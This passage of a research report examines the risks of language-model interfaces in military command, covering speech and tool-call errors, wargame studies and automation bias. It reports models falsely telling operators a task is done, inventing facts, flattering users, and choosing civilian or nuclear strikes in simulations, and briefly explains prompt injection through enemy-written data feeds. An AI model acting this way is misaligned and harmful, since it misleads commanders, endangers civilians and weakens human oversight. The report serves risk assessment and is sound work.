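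Freestone answers that people succeed because they already share so much background knowledge. Schadd and colleagues, whom the paper quotes, give the example that a force should avoid taking casualties. No commander needs to say this, because everyone in the room has already learned it through a common education. Language models have often learned general knowledge of this kind too. When Pu and colleagues removed background knowledge from instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 still succeeded on 92% of the tasks without asking anything, compared with 42% when they removed information about the goal. However, the 92% seems to come from only about a dozen tasks, and a task counted as a success if any one of three attempts worked, whereas in an attack the software gets only one. The agents in the *Coding Agents Are Guessing* tests also coped better with a vaguely worded action than with a vaguely described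 object.

Models can fill in much of what a subordinate would know from training and experience, but not what only the speaker knows, such as which of two trucks the officer was looking at. An interface can supply some of this by giving the model the officer's position, the selected track and the previous orders. This suggests stating an order's purpose in plain words and identifying its target by map selection, coordinates or track number. People can still make mistakes with these, as the crew of the Vincennes did with a track number.

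Freestone also argues separately that agents are too weak to trust, describing them as far from the reliability that consumers need and nowhere near good enough to operate a person's computer. Later products have made these remarks outdated. When the instructions were complete, the agents that Huang and colleagues tested succeeded on three-quarters of their multi-step tasks, each with a five-minute limit, and OpenAI has since released a newer model. Any of Freestone's recommendations that depend on agents being weak would need a new justification.

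The linguistic argument also applies to capable agents, which do not automatically handle ambiguous orders better. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two best models in *AM-Bench* when the instructions were complete, but they came fourth and fifth out of five when something was missing or unclear. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4 did the right thing more often than any other model, but it also acted on the wrong object most often, because it nearly always went ahead.

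Freestone goes too far, though, in concluding that plain language can never work for commanding machines in high-stakes tasks. An order can contain some ambiguity, provided that somebody settles whatever would change the target or the harm before the weapon is released. Clicking on the right truck settles the most important ambiguity, which is the target.

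## Errors the model adds to a clear order

Suppose an officer gives a clear order: "Drone four, watch track 4170 from 800 metres and stay south of the river." There is only one drone four, one track with that number and one river. The order can still go wrong, because software can make mistakes when it turns the speech into text, the text into a tool call, and the drone's data into a report for the officer.

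### Misheard speech

A speech recogniser converts sound into the words the speaker most likely said. When noise covers a word, the recogniser may insert a plausible one instead of leaving a gap. Separate software often detects when someone is speaking, and speech that it misclassifies as silence may never reach the recogniser.

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven current systems in October and November. In a quiet room, the systems made about 4 to 10 errors per hundred spoken words. They differed much more on whispered speech, which soldiers close to an enemy may have to use. In recordings of 107 people, four systems left out between 7% and 31% of whispered words, while six left out fewer than 2%. With a distant microphone and several people talking in the background, even the best system made 39 errors per hundred words. A headset would pick up less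 of the background noise.

Missing words can be harder to notice than wrong ones. Two of the systems cut off at least the last three words of 4 out of 16 whispered messages. If that happened to the officer's order, it could lose "stay south of the river" and still be a complete and sensible order.

Speech recognisers have been tested less on speech under stress. The closest measurement is in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026), where a recogniser made 32 errors per hundred words on body-worn camera recordings of people moving about and talking over each other, though the sample was only 484 words. Specialised training does not eliminate these errors. In *ATCCaps* (2026), a recogniser adapted to air traffic control still made 15 to 20 errors per hundred words, many of them in long call signs and place names.

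Many of these errors are harmless. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) used 250 recorded radio calls from an airport without a control tower. The transcripts contained many wrong words, but a language model could still identify the speaker's aircraft and intention with high accuracy. This works when the rest of the sentence helps the model guess. But if the recogniser wrote 4117 instead of 4170, nothing else in the officer's order would reveal the mistake.

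### The wrong value in a valid command

A language model fills in the fields of a tool call the same way it writes a sentence, by choosing likely tokens. It usually copies a number or name correctly, but the process doesn't guarantee this.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, trained small models, of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to turn smart-home commands into calls to one of 42 functions, and tested them on 591 commands. The models got 4% to 6% of the calls wrong when given a perfect transcript, so those errors came from the language model alone. They got about 10% wrong from clean recordings, and 45% to 55% wrong when background voices were as loud as the speaker.

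In one case, the speech recogniser turned "Turn off the screen brightness" into "turn off this room privately". The language model then wrote a valid command to switch off privacy mode, so a format check would not have caught the error.

Choi and colleagues also tested models that go straight from sound to a tool call without producing a transcript. These handled loud noise better, but they sometimes gave the wrong value of the right kind, such as "rock" for "rap". They also remove a safeguard, because an operator who reads "turn off this room privately" in an on-screen transcript knows at once that something is wrong.

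Larger models would probably make fewer errors, but drones that have to work without a connection can carry only fairly small ones. The models aboard Scout AI's vehicles had about 10 billion parameters. Other tests found the same kind of mistake. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), models often kept the structure of a tool call but not the exact content of its fields. *Audio2Tool* (2026) found that current systems handle isolated commands reliably but have trouble filling in the details accurately.

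Air traffic control instructions are closer to military orders than smart-home commands are. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested models on accurate transcripts of 1,000 radio messages from Singapore's Changi Airport. The models had to identify the type of action and every safety-critical detail. GPT-5.1 did best, getting everything right in 42% of messages. The leading models were good at identifying call signs but much worse at identifying runways and conditions such as where an aircraft must stop. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got no messages completely right when it was used with general-purpose speech recognisers.

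These results probably understate how well the models would perform in service, because Chang and colleagues did not train them for the task and required answers to match the researchers' own labels closely. Even so, the results show that a model can correctly identify the type of order it has received and still get the runway wrong.

### Invented facts

A language model that summarises reports produces text that is likely to follow from them, which can include plausible details that no report contains. These invented details appear in the same confident prose as the rest. This may be why a chatbot's output for a US special operations analyst included the claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts.

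The Pentagon has not published how often the language tools in Maven invent facts. Observers saw no invented facts in the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, but the best tool there had specially prepared data. A useful test would give the model real intelligence reports, including incomplete and contradictory ones, and count the unsupported statements and omissions in its summaries.

Asking a model the same question several times can catch some of the information it makes up. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) cites earlier research that found a model's answers tend to vary more when it is making something up. The method misses made-up information that the model repeats every time.

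### Different answers to the same question

A model can also give different advice when asked the same question again. Most systems choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A different token early in the answer can change the rest of it. Rewording the question can also change the advice, even at a temperature of zero, because it changes which tokens are likely.

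Shrivastava and colleagues asked five models to advise the US president in an imagined crisis with China over Taiwan. They scored the difference between answers from 0, for identical texts, to about 1, for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms scores about 0.08, and they treated anything above 0.25 as a difference in meaning. All five models scored above 0.25 when given the same prompt repeatedly. In one answer, GPT-4 advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. In another, it advised spending $200 million on automated defences and letting sailors use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats.

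When the researchers turned off the model's randomness by setting the temperature to zero, and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the answers differed less, but still by more than synonyms would explain. An armed force therefore cannot get consistent advice just by changing this setting, since two officers will rarely phrase a question identically.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. It asked every question five times, with the options in random order. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. The figure was 72% for Gemini and 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2. For 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

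This test repeated the same questions without rewording them, and it had no human comparison. Experts might also disagree with each other, or change their own answers a week later. But a commander usually knows that one adviser's answer is an opinion, and could easily mistake a single answer from software for the result of a fixed procedure. Consistency also would not make the advice good. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation questions, but it also selected nuclear weapons use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

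### A false report that the task is done

At the end of a task, the model writes a report based on text it received from other software. If the drone's software returns "command accepted", the model may write "Drone four is watching track 4170" even though the drone has not moved. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) distinguishes between writing a command, sending it, and finding out what happened afterwards, which such a report can confuse.

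The survey gives no rate for false reports, but it describes a test of voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The test checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. The agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. The test appears to be *τ-Voice* (2026), which used voice models that OpenAI, Google and xAI released between December 2025 and February 2026.

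Most attempts failed, but these figures do not show how often an agent told the customer that a failed attempt had succeeded. A commander would need that figure, because failures are harder to respond to when the software reports them as successes. The safest check is to compare the order with the drone's position and status data instead of relying on the model's report.

### How small errors add up

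An order may pass through all five of these stages, since software has to hear it, fill in the command, summarise the relevant intelligence, recommend a response and report the result. Errors compound here as they do in the Air Force's linked planning tools. If each stage is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the share of orders that get through without one is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90

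About one order in ten would contain at least one error, although each stage looks reliable by itself.

Real errors are not independent, because the same conditions tend to cause several of them. Suppose that one order in ten comes from someone under fire. In quiet conditions, each stage is right 99.9% of the time. Under fire, with noise, hurried speech and incomplete reports, each is right 81% of the time. The average for each stage is still 98%, and 93% of all orders get through without an error, which is better than before. But only 35% of the orders given under fire do, and a test that reported only the average would not show this.

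Checks are also less effective when they tend to miss the same errors. Two checks that each miss 2% of errors would together miss one error in 2,500 if they were independent, but one in 50 if they always missed the same errors. Adding a second speech recogniser may therefore help less than expected. Among the 220 recordings in other languages and dialects that Mansoor and colleagues used, 21 were hard for all eleven systems, and 20 of those were in Gulf or Saudi Arabic.

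Errors can also carry forward from one stage to the next. If the recogniser writes the wrong track number, the model may copy it into the command, retrieve intelligence on the wrong vehicle and report that the drone is watching that vehicle. Every later stage has worked correctly, so their results agree, which makes the mistake look more credible.

### Drinkall's simulated air conflict

A model can also process an order correctly and then recommend an unlawful target. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Toby Drinkall, 2025) studied this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional countries in an air conflict that lasted 14 turns. Each turn, the model chose three actions for each country from a list of 30, and then all six countries received a summary of the results.

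Fifteen of the 30 actions were attacks. Five were on military targets, such as an airbase, and five on civilian targets, such as a hospital or refugee camp. The other five were on dual-use targets, such as a bridge or power station that serves both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets and estimated how many civilians each would harm. The estimates came from averages of three historical attacks on each kind of target: 5 casualties for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The last two columns below give the average estimate per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, early and late in the conflict.

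| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | Casualties per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | about 1 in 6 | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o | about 1 in 3 | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | about 2 in 3 | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |

All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations, and all three chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went on. Llama struck civilian targets significantly more than Gemini did, but the sample was too small to tell whether GPT-4o differed from either. The models did not differ clearly in their strikes on dual-use targets. Such strikes can be lawful if the military advantage is great enough and the attacker takes proper precautions. The region made little difference overall.

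If each country used all its actions, a simulation contained 252 choices, and civilian strikes made up about 1.4% of Llama's choices and 0.4% of Gemini's. Picking at random would have given 17%. The models mostly avoided civilian targets, but Llama made enough choices that it still hit at least one in most simulations.

Drinkall points out that the long list of attacks may have encouraged aggression and that the casualty figures are useful only for comparing models. The study also had no human players to compare the models with.

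### What simulated choices show about a real interface

A model's behaviour in such simulations can change a great deal with its instructions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) adapted the earlier wargame that Drinkall's design was based on. They ran ten simulations of each version with one small model, Mistral 7B. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to write down ways of reducing risk before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions.

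Elbaum and Panter's results weaken the claim that language models are inherently escalatory, and they conclude that calls to restrict the models in national security are premature. But the countries in their study still escalated over the 14 days, though less, and the study did not measure whether they achieved their aims. Wording can also increase escalation. DeepSeek chose nuclear options 8 percentage points more often when Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. If a few sentences can change the advice this much, whoever writes the model's standing instructions has a large influence on it, and a commander may never see those instructions.

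None of these simulations tested a language interface under human command. The models chose actions and the simulation carried them out, whereas in a real strike, staff would check the target and a commander would decide. Most officers would reject a proposal to bomb a hospital, but they might be less likely to notice that a railway station was ranked slightly too high. Finding out would require tests with human participants. Simulations without them can still show which kinds of bad proposals a model produces, and whether one model produces them more often than another under the same conditions.

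Nobody appears to have repeated Drinkall's simulation with newer models, but other researchers have tested some on related questions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) placed GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude and Gemini in simulated nuclear crises. On a scale where 1,000 means strategic nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median level of escalation was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Some change in strategy is reasonable under a deadline, but a change this large is a reason to test models under time pressure as well as without it.

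*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on military decisions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Where a legal limit applied, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with the law of war in 92%, 88.5% and 85% of cases. Three models small enough to run on a laptop complied in 31% to 38.5% of cases, and in 7.5% to 14.5% after they were compressed to save memory. The exact scores are uncertain because three AI judges marked the answers, using checklists from military lawyers, and two of those judges were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The gap between the large and small models is too wide for the marking to explain. A force that tests its interface with a large model in a data centre would therefore learn little about how the small version it puts on a vehicle will perform.

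### When an enemy writes the data

The errors described so far are accidents, but an enemy can also cause errors deliberately. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens that contains the developer's standing instructions, the officer's order and the documents it has to read. Conventional software can keep commands and data apart, so a database can store the word "delete" without deleting anything, but a language model has no equally firm boundary. Developers train models to follow instructions only from the developer and the user, which makes the correct behaviour likely but not certain. The model may therefore follow instructions that an enemy has placed in a data feed.

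Military systems are especially exposed because much intelligence consists of things an enemy wrote or said. A model that can only answer questions might produce a misleading summary, but one that can also send tool calls might issue a command that no officer gave. Restricting the model's tools while it reads outside material limits the damage, as does having separate software check every command.

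An enemy who finds a weakness in the model can wait to exploit it until an attack is under way, and can exploit it in every system that runs the same model. An error rate measured in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to this danger.

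## Why operators accept what the system tells them

An officer who has to approve a language model's recommendation can catch its mistakes only by checking it. Automation bias makes people check too little, which leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a "launcher" that the drone video shows to be a tractor. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something, such as a school beside the target, because the software did not flag it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that the bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system, even when a person formally has the last word.

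### The 1999 experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early test of both errors in 1999. According to Aviation Today (2000), it was the first study to directly compare how people performed cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help.

Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were never wrong.

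*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which students responded to 100 events with or without an automated aid. The aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

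These students followed the aid when it was wrong even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. An armed force judging such an aid would need to consider how serious the new errors are as well as average accuracy, since hitting the wrong building is much worse than missing a gauge reading. The aid also did not make the work feel easier or improve the students' tracking, which is a reason to test claims of reduced workload.

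Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes a simulator test in which an alert falsely indicated an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, none of which appeared. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then said on a questionnaire that such an alert alone did not justify doing so.

### What makes people more likely to accept advice

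Operators accept what a system tells them partly because it has usually been right. If a system is right 95% of the time, so is a reviewer who approves everything without looking, and checking will usually seem a waste of effort. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Better software may therefore make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

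In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested other causes on 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and smaller powers such as Sweden. Participants first practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. In each of ten further rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice, which might be right or wrong, from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

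People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about three or four percentage points, and also when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Of those who had got every practice round wrong, more than 25% switched after AI advice, compared with 18% of those who had got every one right. Relying more on advice is often sensible when a task is hard or one is bad at it. This is a bias only when people rely on the advice more than its accuracy justifies.

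The best-known result, from Horowitz and Kahn, is that people with a little experience of AI were the most likely to switch answers after AI advice. They combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those with somewhat more experience and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

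The curve measures willingness to follow advice, whether right or wrong, so someone who ignored every recommendation would look like the least biased person in the study. More direct evidence that experience helps comes from people who had done badly in practice. Those with more AI background used the advice better, with accuracy rising from around 50% to nearly 70%. The many Pentagon staff who have used a chatbot only for office work could be near the top of the curve, with enough experience to trust AI but not enough to know when it fails. This is conjecture, because the study did not include them and took place before ChatGPT became popular.

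### Cadets, and the opposite mistake

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2% for the survey group, after adjusting for sex, age, practice scores and views of AI.

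This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but it does not prove that their training made the difference. The two surveys were three years apart, fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and West Point may attract people who are already more careful. The cadets also weren't tired, facing an enemy or making decisions with lives at stake. The AI gave a one-line answer, and the design could not test for omissions.

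Distrusting a system too much, which researchers call algorithm aversion, can be just as harmful as trusting it too much. A distrustful operator may dismiss a correct warning that a building is a school. Officials reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and members of the public in 45.1%, and conclude that training had not reduced distrust.

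Those two figures probably overstate the problem. Kahn and colleagues say they selected cases in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, which is about 524 (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 possible conditions). If the analysis included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, it counted keeping a correct answer as rejecting correct advice.

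Another experiment, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), gives clearer evidence that people both reject correct advice and accept wrong advice. When the advice came without an explanation, participants followed correct advice 69.9% of the time and overrode wrong advice only 40.0% of the time. Telling staff to be more sceptical in general could lead them to accept less wrong advice but also to reject more correct advice.

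### What conversation adds

The aids in the cockpit and aircraft experiments gave short instructions or answers. A language model can also give reasons, respond to doubts and adapt its wording to the user.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how much more often people accept an AI adviser's wrong answer when they can discuss the question with it. The participants were psychology students, who first answered 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability. In the third of four experiments, the researchers then took, for each of 420 students, the correct answer the student was most confident in (95% on average) and had an AI adviser give a wrong one. When the adviser only stated its answer, 17% of students switched to it. When students could discuss the question with the adviser for up to five minutes,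 42% switched.

The students also did not learn on their own which advisers to distrust. Before that last question, the adviser had been right on four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser with the good record persuaded 67% and the one with the bad record 21%. Among those who didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

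Feedback in targeting is often slow or missing. Pictures taken after a strike may show that a building collapsed but not who was using it, and an analyst may never learn whether a summary was correct. An officer can therefore use an interface for months without finding out how often it is wrong.

The size of the effect cannot be applied directly to military systems. Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to persuade people and allowed it to give false information, whereas a military interface should be designed to help. The students were not experts on the questions, and an analyst who knows a region well may be harder to persuade. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of back-and-forth discussion, because the short hints included neither.

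In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) at the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities tested written explanations without any discussion. They asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw the details of the case and a language model's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

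Neutral explanations made people follow the model more often but did not make their decisions more accurate. A further analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down and did not clearly raise reliance, perhaps because the exaggerated language put readers off. If so, a calm explanation may be more of a problem than an obviously persuasive one.

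Explanations can help people follow good advice without helping them recognise bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode hardly changed, going from 40.0% to 37.7%.

CSET warns that language models can mislead users by presenting errors confidently and inventing justifications for them. In an experiment by Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people solving reasoning problems could consult a chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers in a confident style. They accepted the wrong answers about 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. Researchers would have to test the same errors in a hesitant style to find out how much the confident tone contributes.

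There is more direct evidence on agreement with the user. A Princeton paper from February 2026, quoted by Washington Technology, found that a popular chatbot's normal replies made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth, much as evidence chosen to confirm their existing beliefs did. Flattery was also the tactic most closely associated with success in the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, although this does not prove that it caused the success. An officer who types "Confirm that this compound is still military" might get a similarly agreeable reply, but nobody appears to have tested this with targeting staff.

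People may check less when they can't see the data behind an answer, though this too is conjecture. In the experiments on cockpit gauges, aircraft and exam results, the evidence was on the screen. An officer who reads a language model's summary of 200 reports may have none of them in view. Checking would mean opening the reports one by one, so over-trust could well be worse than in the experiments.

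### A flawed plan at the Army War College

The best-known account of military staff accepting a language model's plan is in *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026). The paper describes a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, during a course for the staff of army headquarters that oversee whole regions. One team used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran GPT-4o on a classified network, and asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

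In a game described by Wilcox and Metcalf, the players built on a plan that looked sound but required resources their team did not have. They noticed the problem only after thirty minutes, and even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost because of the delay. They interpret the episode as anchoring, in which a first suggestion limits the alternatives that people then consider.

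In an exercise on 1 July about a Chinese cyberattack, Army strategists on a basic course wrote policy proposals without considering Taiwan, and the model's output did not mention it either. This looks like an error of omission, but the students rejected the model's first recommendation in favour of a much less aggressive policy, so they were not following it blindly.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. No comparison team played the same game without the model, and a confident colonel's bad first draft might have anchored the players just as firmly. Their broader claim, that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent, goes well beyond one older model's failure to mention Taiwan, which the students also left out. The July games do show that trained staff can find a fault in a model's plan and still hesitate to drop the plan.

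### The triage trap

Automation bias affects how people judge the options in front of them. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), written by an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a separate problem, in which software determines which options a commander sees. In Talbert's example, a system filters out the alternatives and presents a single "best" target. The commander can examine that target carefully and still never learn that there was a better one, or that the evidence also fitted a harmless explanation.

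Talbert contrasts the triage trap with the case of the Patriot missile crews of 2003, who could see contrary evidence but trusted their system over it. Students in Skitka's experiment who missed an unannounced event could also have seen it by looking at the gauges. A commander in the triage trap has no contrary evidence to look at, so being more sceptical of what is on the screen does not help.

A training exercise gives some idea of how this could happen. Talbert played on the enemy side, which used AI to watch a hotel's security cameras. Someone from the opposing team left through a side exit with their head down, wearing a simple disguise. The software ranked that camera's video below clips from elsewhere. Another sensor later suggested that the person had gone, so an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk. Without the second sensor, the analyst would have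 had no reason to look.

Some filtering is unavoidable, since no commander could read the hundreds of options per problem that some tools produced in the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment. Human staff also discard options before a briefing, but a commander can ask them what they left out and why. It is unclear whether software filters worse than staff do. Armed forces could find out by regularly giving analysts a random sample of what the software discarded and counting how many items they would have kept. Nobody appears to have published such a count, so the triage trap is still a plausible argument supported by anecdotes.

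### What 1,000 recommendations look like

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The number of wrong recommendations that people approve is

wrong recommendations × (1 − share that reviewers catch).

If the software makes 50 wrong recommendations, reviewers who catch 80% of them approve 10, while reviewers who catch 30% approve 35. The software is the same in both cases, and a person has approved every strike. This is why witnesses at the September 2026 congressional hearing doubted that human approval guarantees control.

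Reviewers also approve more errors when the system produces more recommendations. If faster software produces 5,000 recommendations with the same 5% error rate, 250 are wrong, and even careful reviewers who catch 80% of the errors approve 50. To keep the number of approved errors at ten, they would have to catch 96%, probably with less time for each recommendation.

Better software can make up for worse reviewing. If 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who catch 30% of the errors approve the other seven, fewer than the careful reviewers approved with the weaker system. So evidence that people trust a system too much does not by itself show that they would be safer without it. An armed force needs to know both the software's error rate and the share of errors that its reviewers catch.

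The number of correct recommendations that reviewers reject also matters. Suppose the careful reviewers reject 95 of the 950 correct recommendations (10%) and the others reject 19 (2%). The careful group approves 25 fewer wrong recommendations but also rejects 76 more correct ones. Many commanders would accept that tradeoff for strikes that could kill civilians, but they might not for warnings of incoming missiles.

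### Remedies and their costs

Some experimental evidence suggests that training reduces errors of commission. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka taught some of them about automation bias and how to avoid it. Those students followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with normal training. Telling students that they *must* verify the aid's instructions did not significantly help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Adding a second crew member made no difference either, although that person also had arithmetic to do. None of these measures reduced errors of omission.

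This result is evidence against two of the easiest remedies, a warning on the screen and an order to check. Wilcox and Metcalf suggest making models fail in front of planners during training, which fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that people need feedback to learn when to distrust an adviser. But such lessons can go out of date when a supplier replaces the model. CSET recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of their units. This seems sensible, but the recommendation comes without test results showing how many more errors certified operators catch.

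Systems could also show their uncertainty, which can help people recognise unreliable advice, think more carefully and avoid over-reliance, according to a review of earlier research in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). However, the system has to detect that uncertainty first, and a model that has overlooked a second blue truck will not. Before adding confidence scores to a display, developers would need to test whether recommendations marked 90% are right about 90% of the time.

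People can also record their own judgement before they see the system's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. The practice is less reliable when the system argues back. All the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had recorded an answer beforehand, but conversation still led 42% of them to abandon an answer they were almost sure of. At the War College, the organisers had discouraged the team from using the model at the start because of problems in earlier games, but the players still anchored on its plan once they had access.

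Deciding first also takes time, and someone who must study the images before seeing the recommendation loses some of the speed the software was meant to provide. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), whose work Marusich and colleagues review, found that some measures against over-reliance on language models worked but slowed decisions. In missile defence, there may be no time for such measures.

Talbert therefore proposes slowing down only decisions with irreversible consequences and leaving the rest at machine speed. For the irreversible decisions, one person should find the target and another should approve it, writing one sentence on why it qualifies. The system should also hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and make questioning a target as easy as approving it. Talbert admits that separate reviewers require more staff and time, and that people under pressure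 may find workarounds or write the sentence as a formality. An approver could satisfy the rule by pasting in the model's own explanation without checking anything.

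## What air-defence incidents show about people and automated systems

Long before language models existed, air-defence crews used automated systems to help them decide, often within minutes, whether to fire. Official inquiries into several of their mistakes compared the systems' records with what the crews had believed. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misreported data that their system had largely right, whereas in 2003 Patriot missile crews fired because their system had wrongly classified friendly aircraft.

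### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iranian military aircraft used the same airport, and US intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. The USS Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. About seven minutes after detecting the airliner on radar, the ship hit it with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

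The Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the sequence of events from the tapes of Aegis, the combat system that tracks aircraft and controls the ship's missiles. Aegis also collects signals from IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and receives a code in reply. Military aircraft use Mode II codes. Airliners reply in Mode III, but military aircraft can too.

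The table sets the recorded data beside the crew's words and actions. Distances are in nautical miles and times are in GMT.

| Time | Aegis data on the airliner | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 ft, Mode III code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy"; several people believe they hear a report of an F-14 fighter |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft; its track number changes from 4474 to 4131 | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
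| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft, still Mode III only | The supervisor sees a Mode II code and announces a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 ft | The captain, Will Rogers, decides to hold fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | Late in the minute, reports begin that the aircraft is descending |
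| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 ft | Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05; the first missile hits at 06:54:43, at 13,500 ft |

The airliner climbed throughout and stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, but it flew more than three miles from the centre line. Rogers found this suspicious because the airliners his crew had watched before had kept close to the middle.

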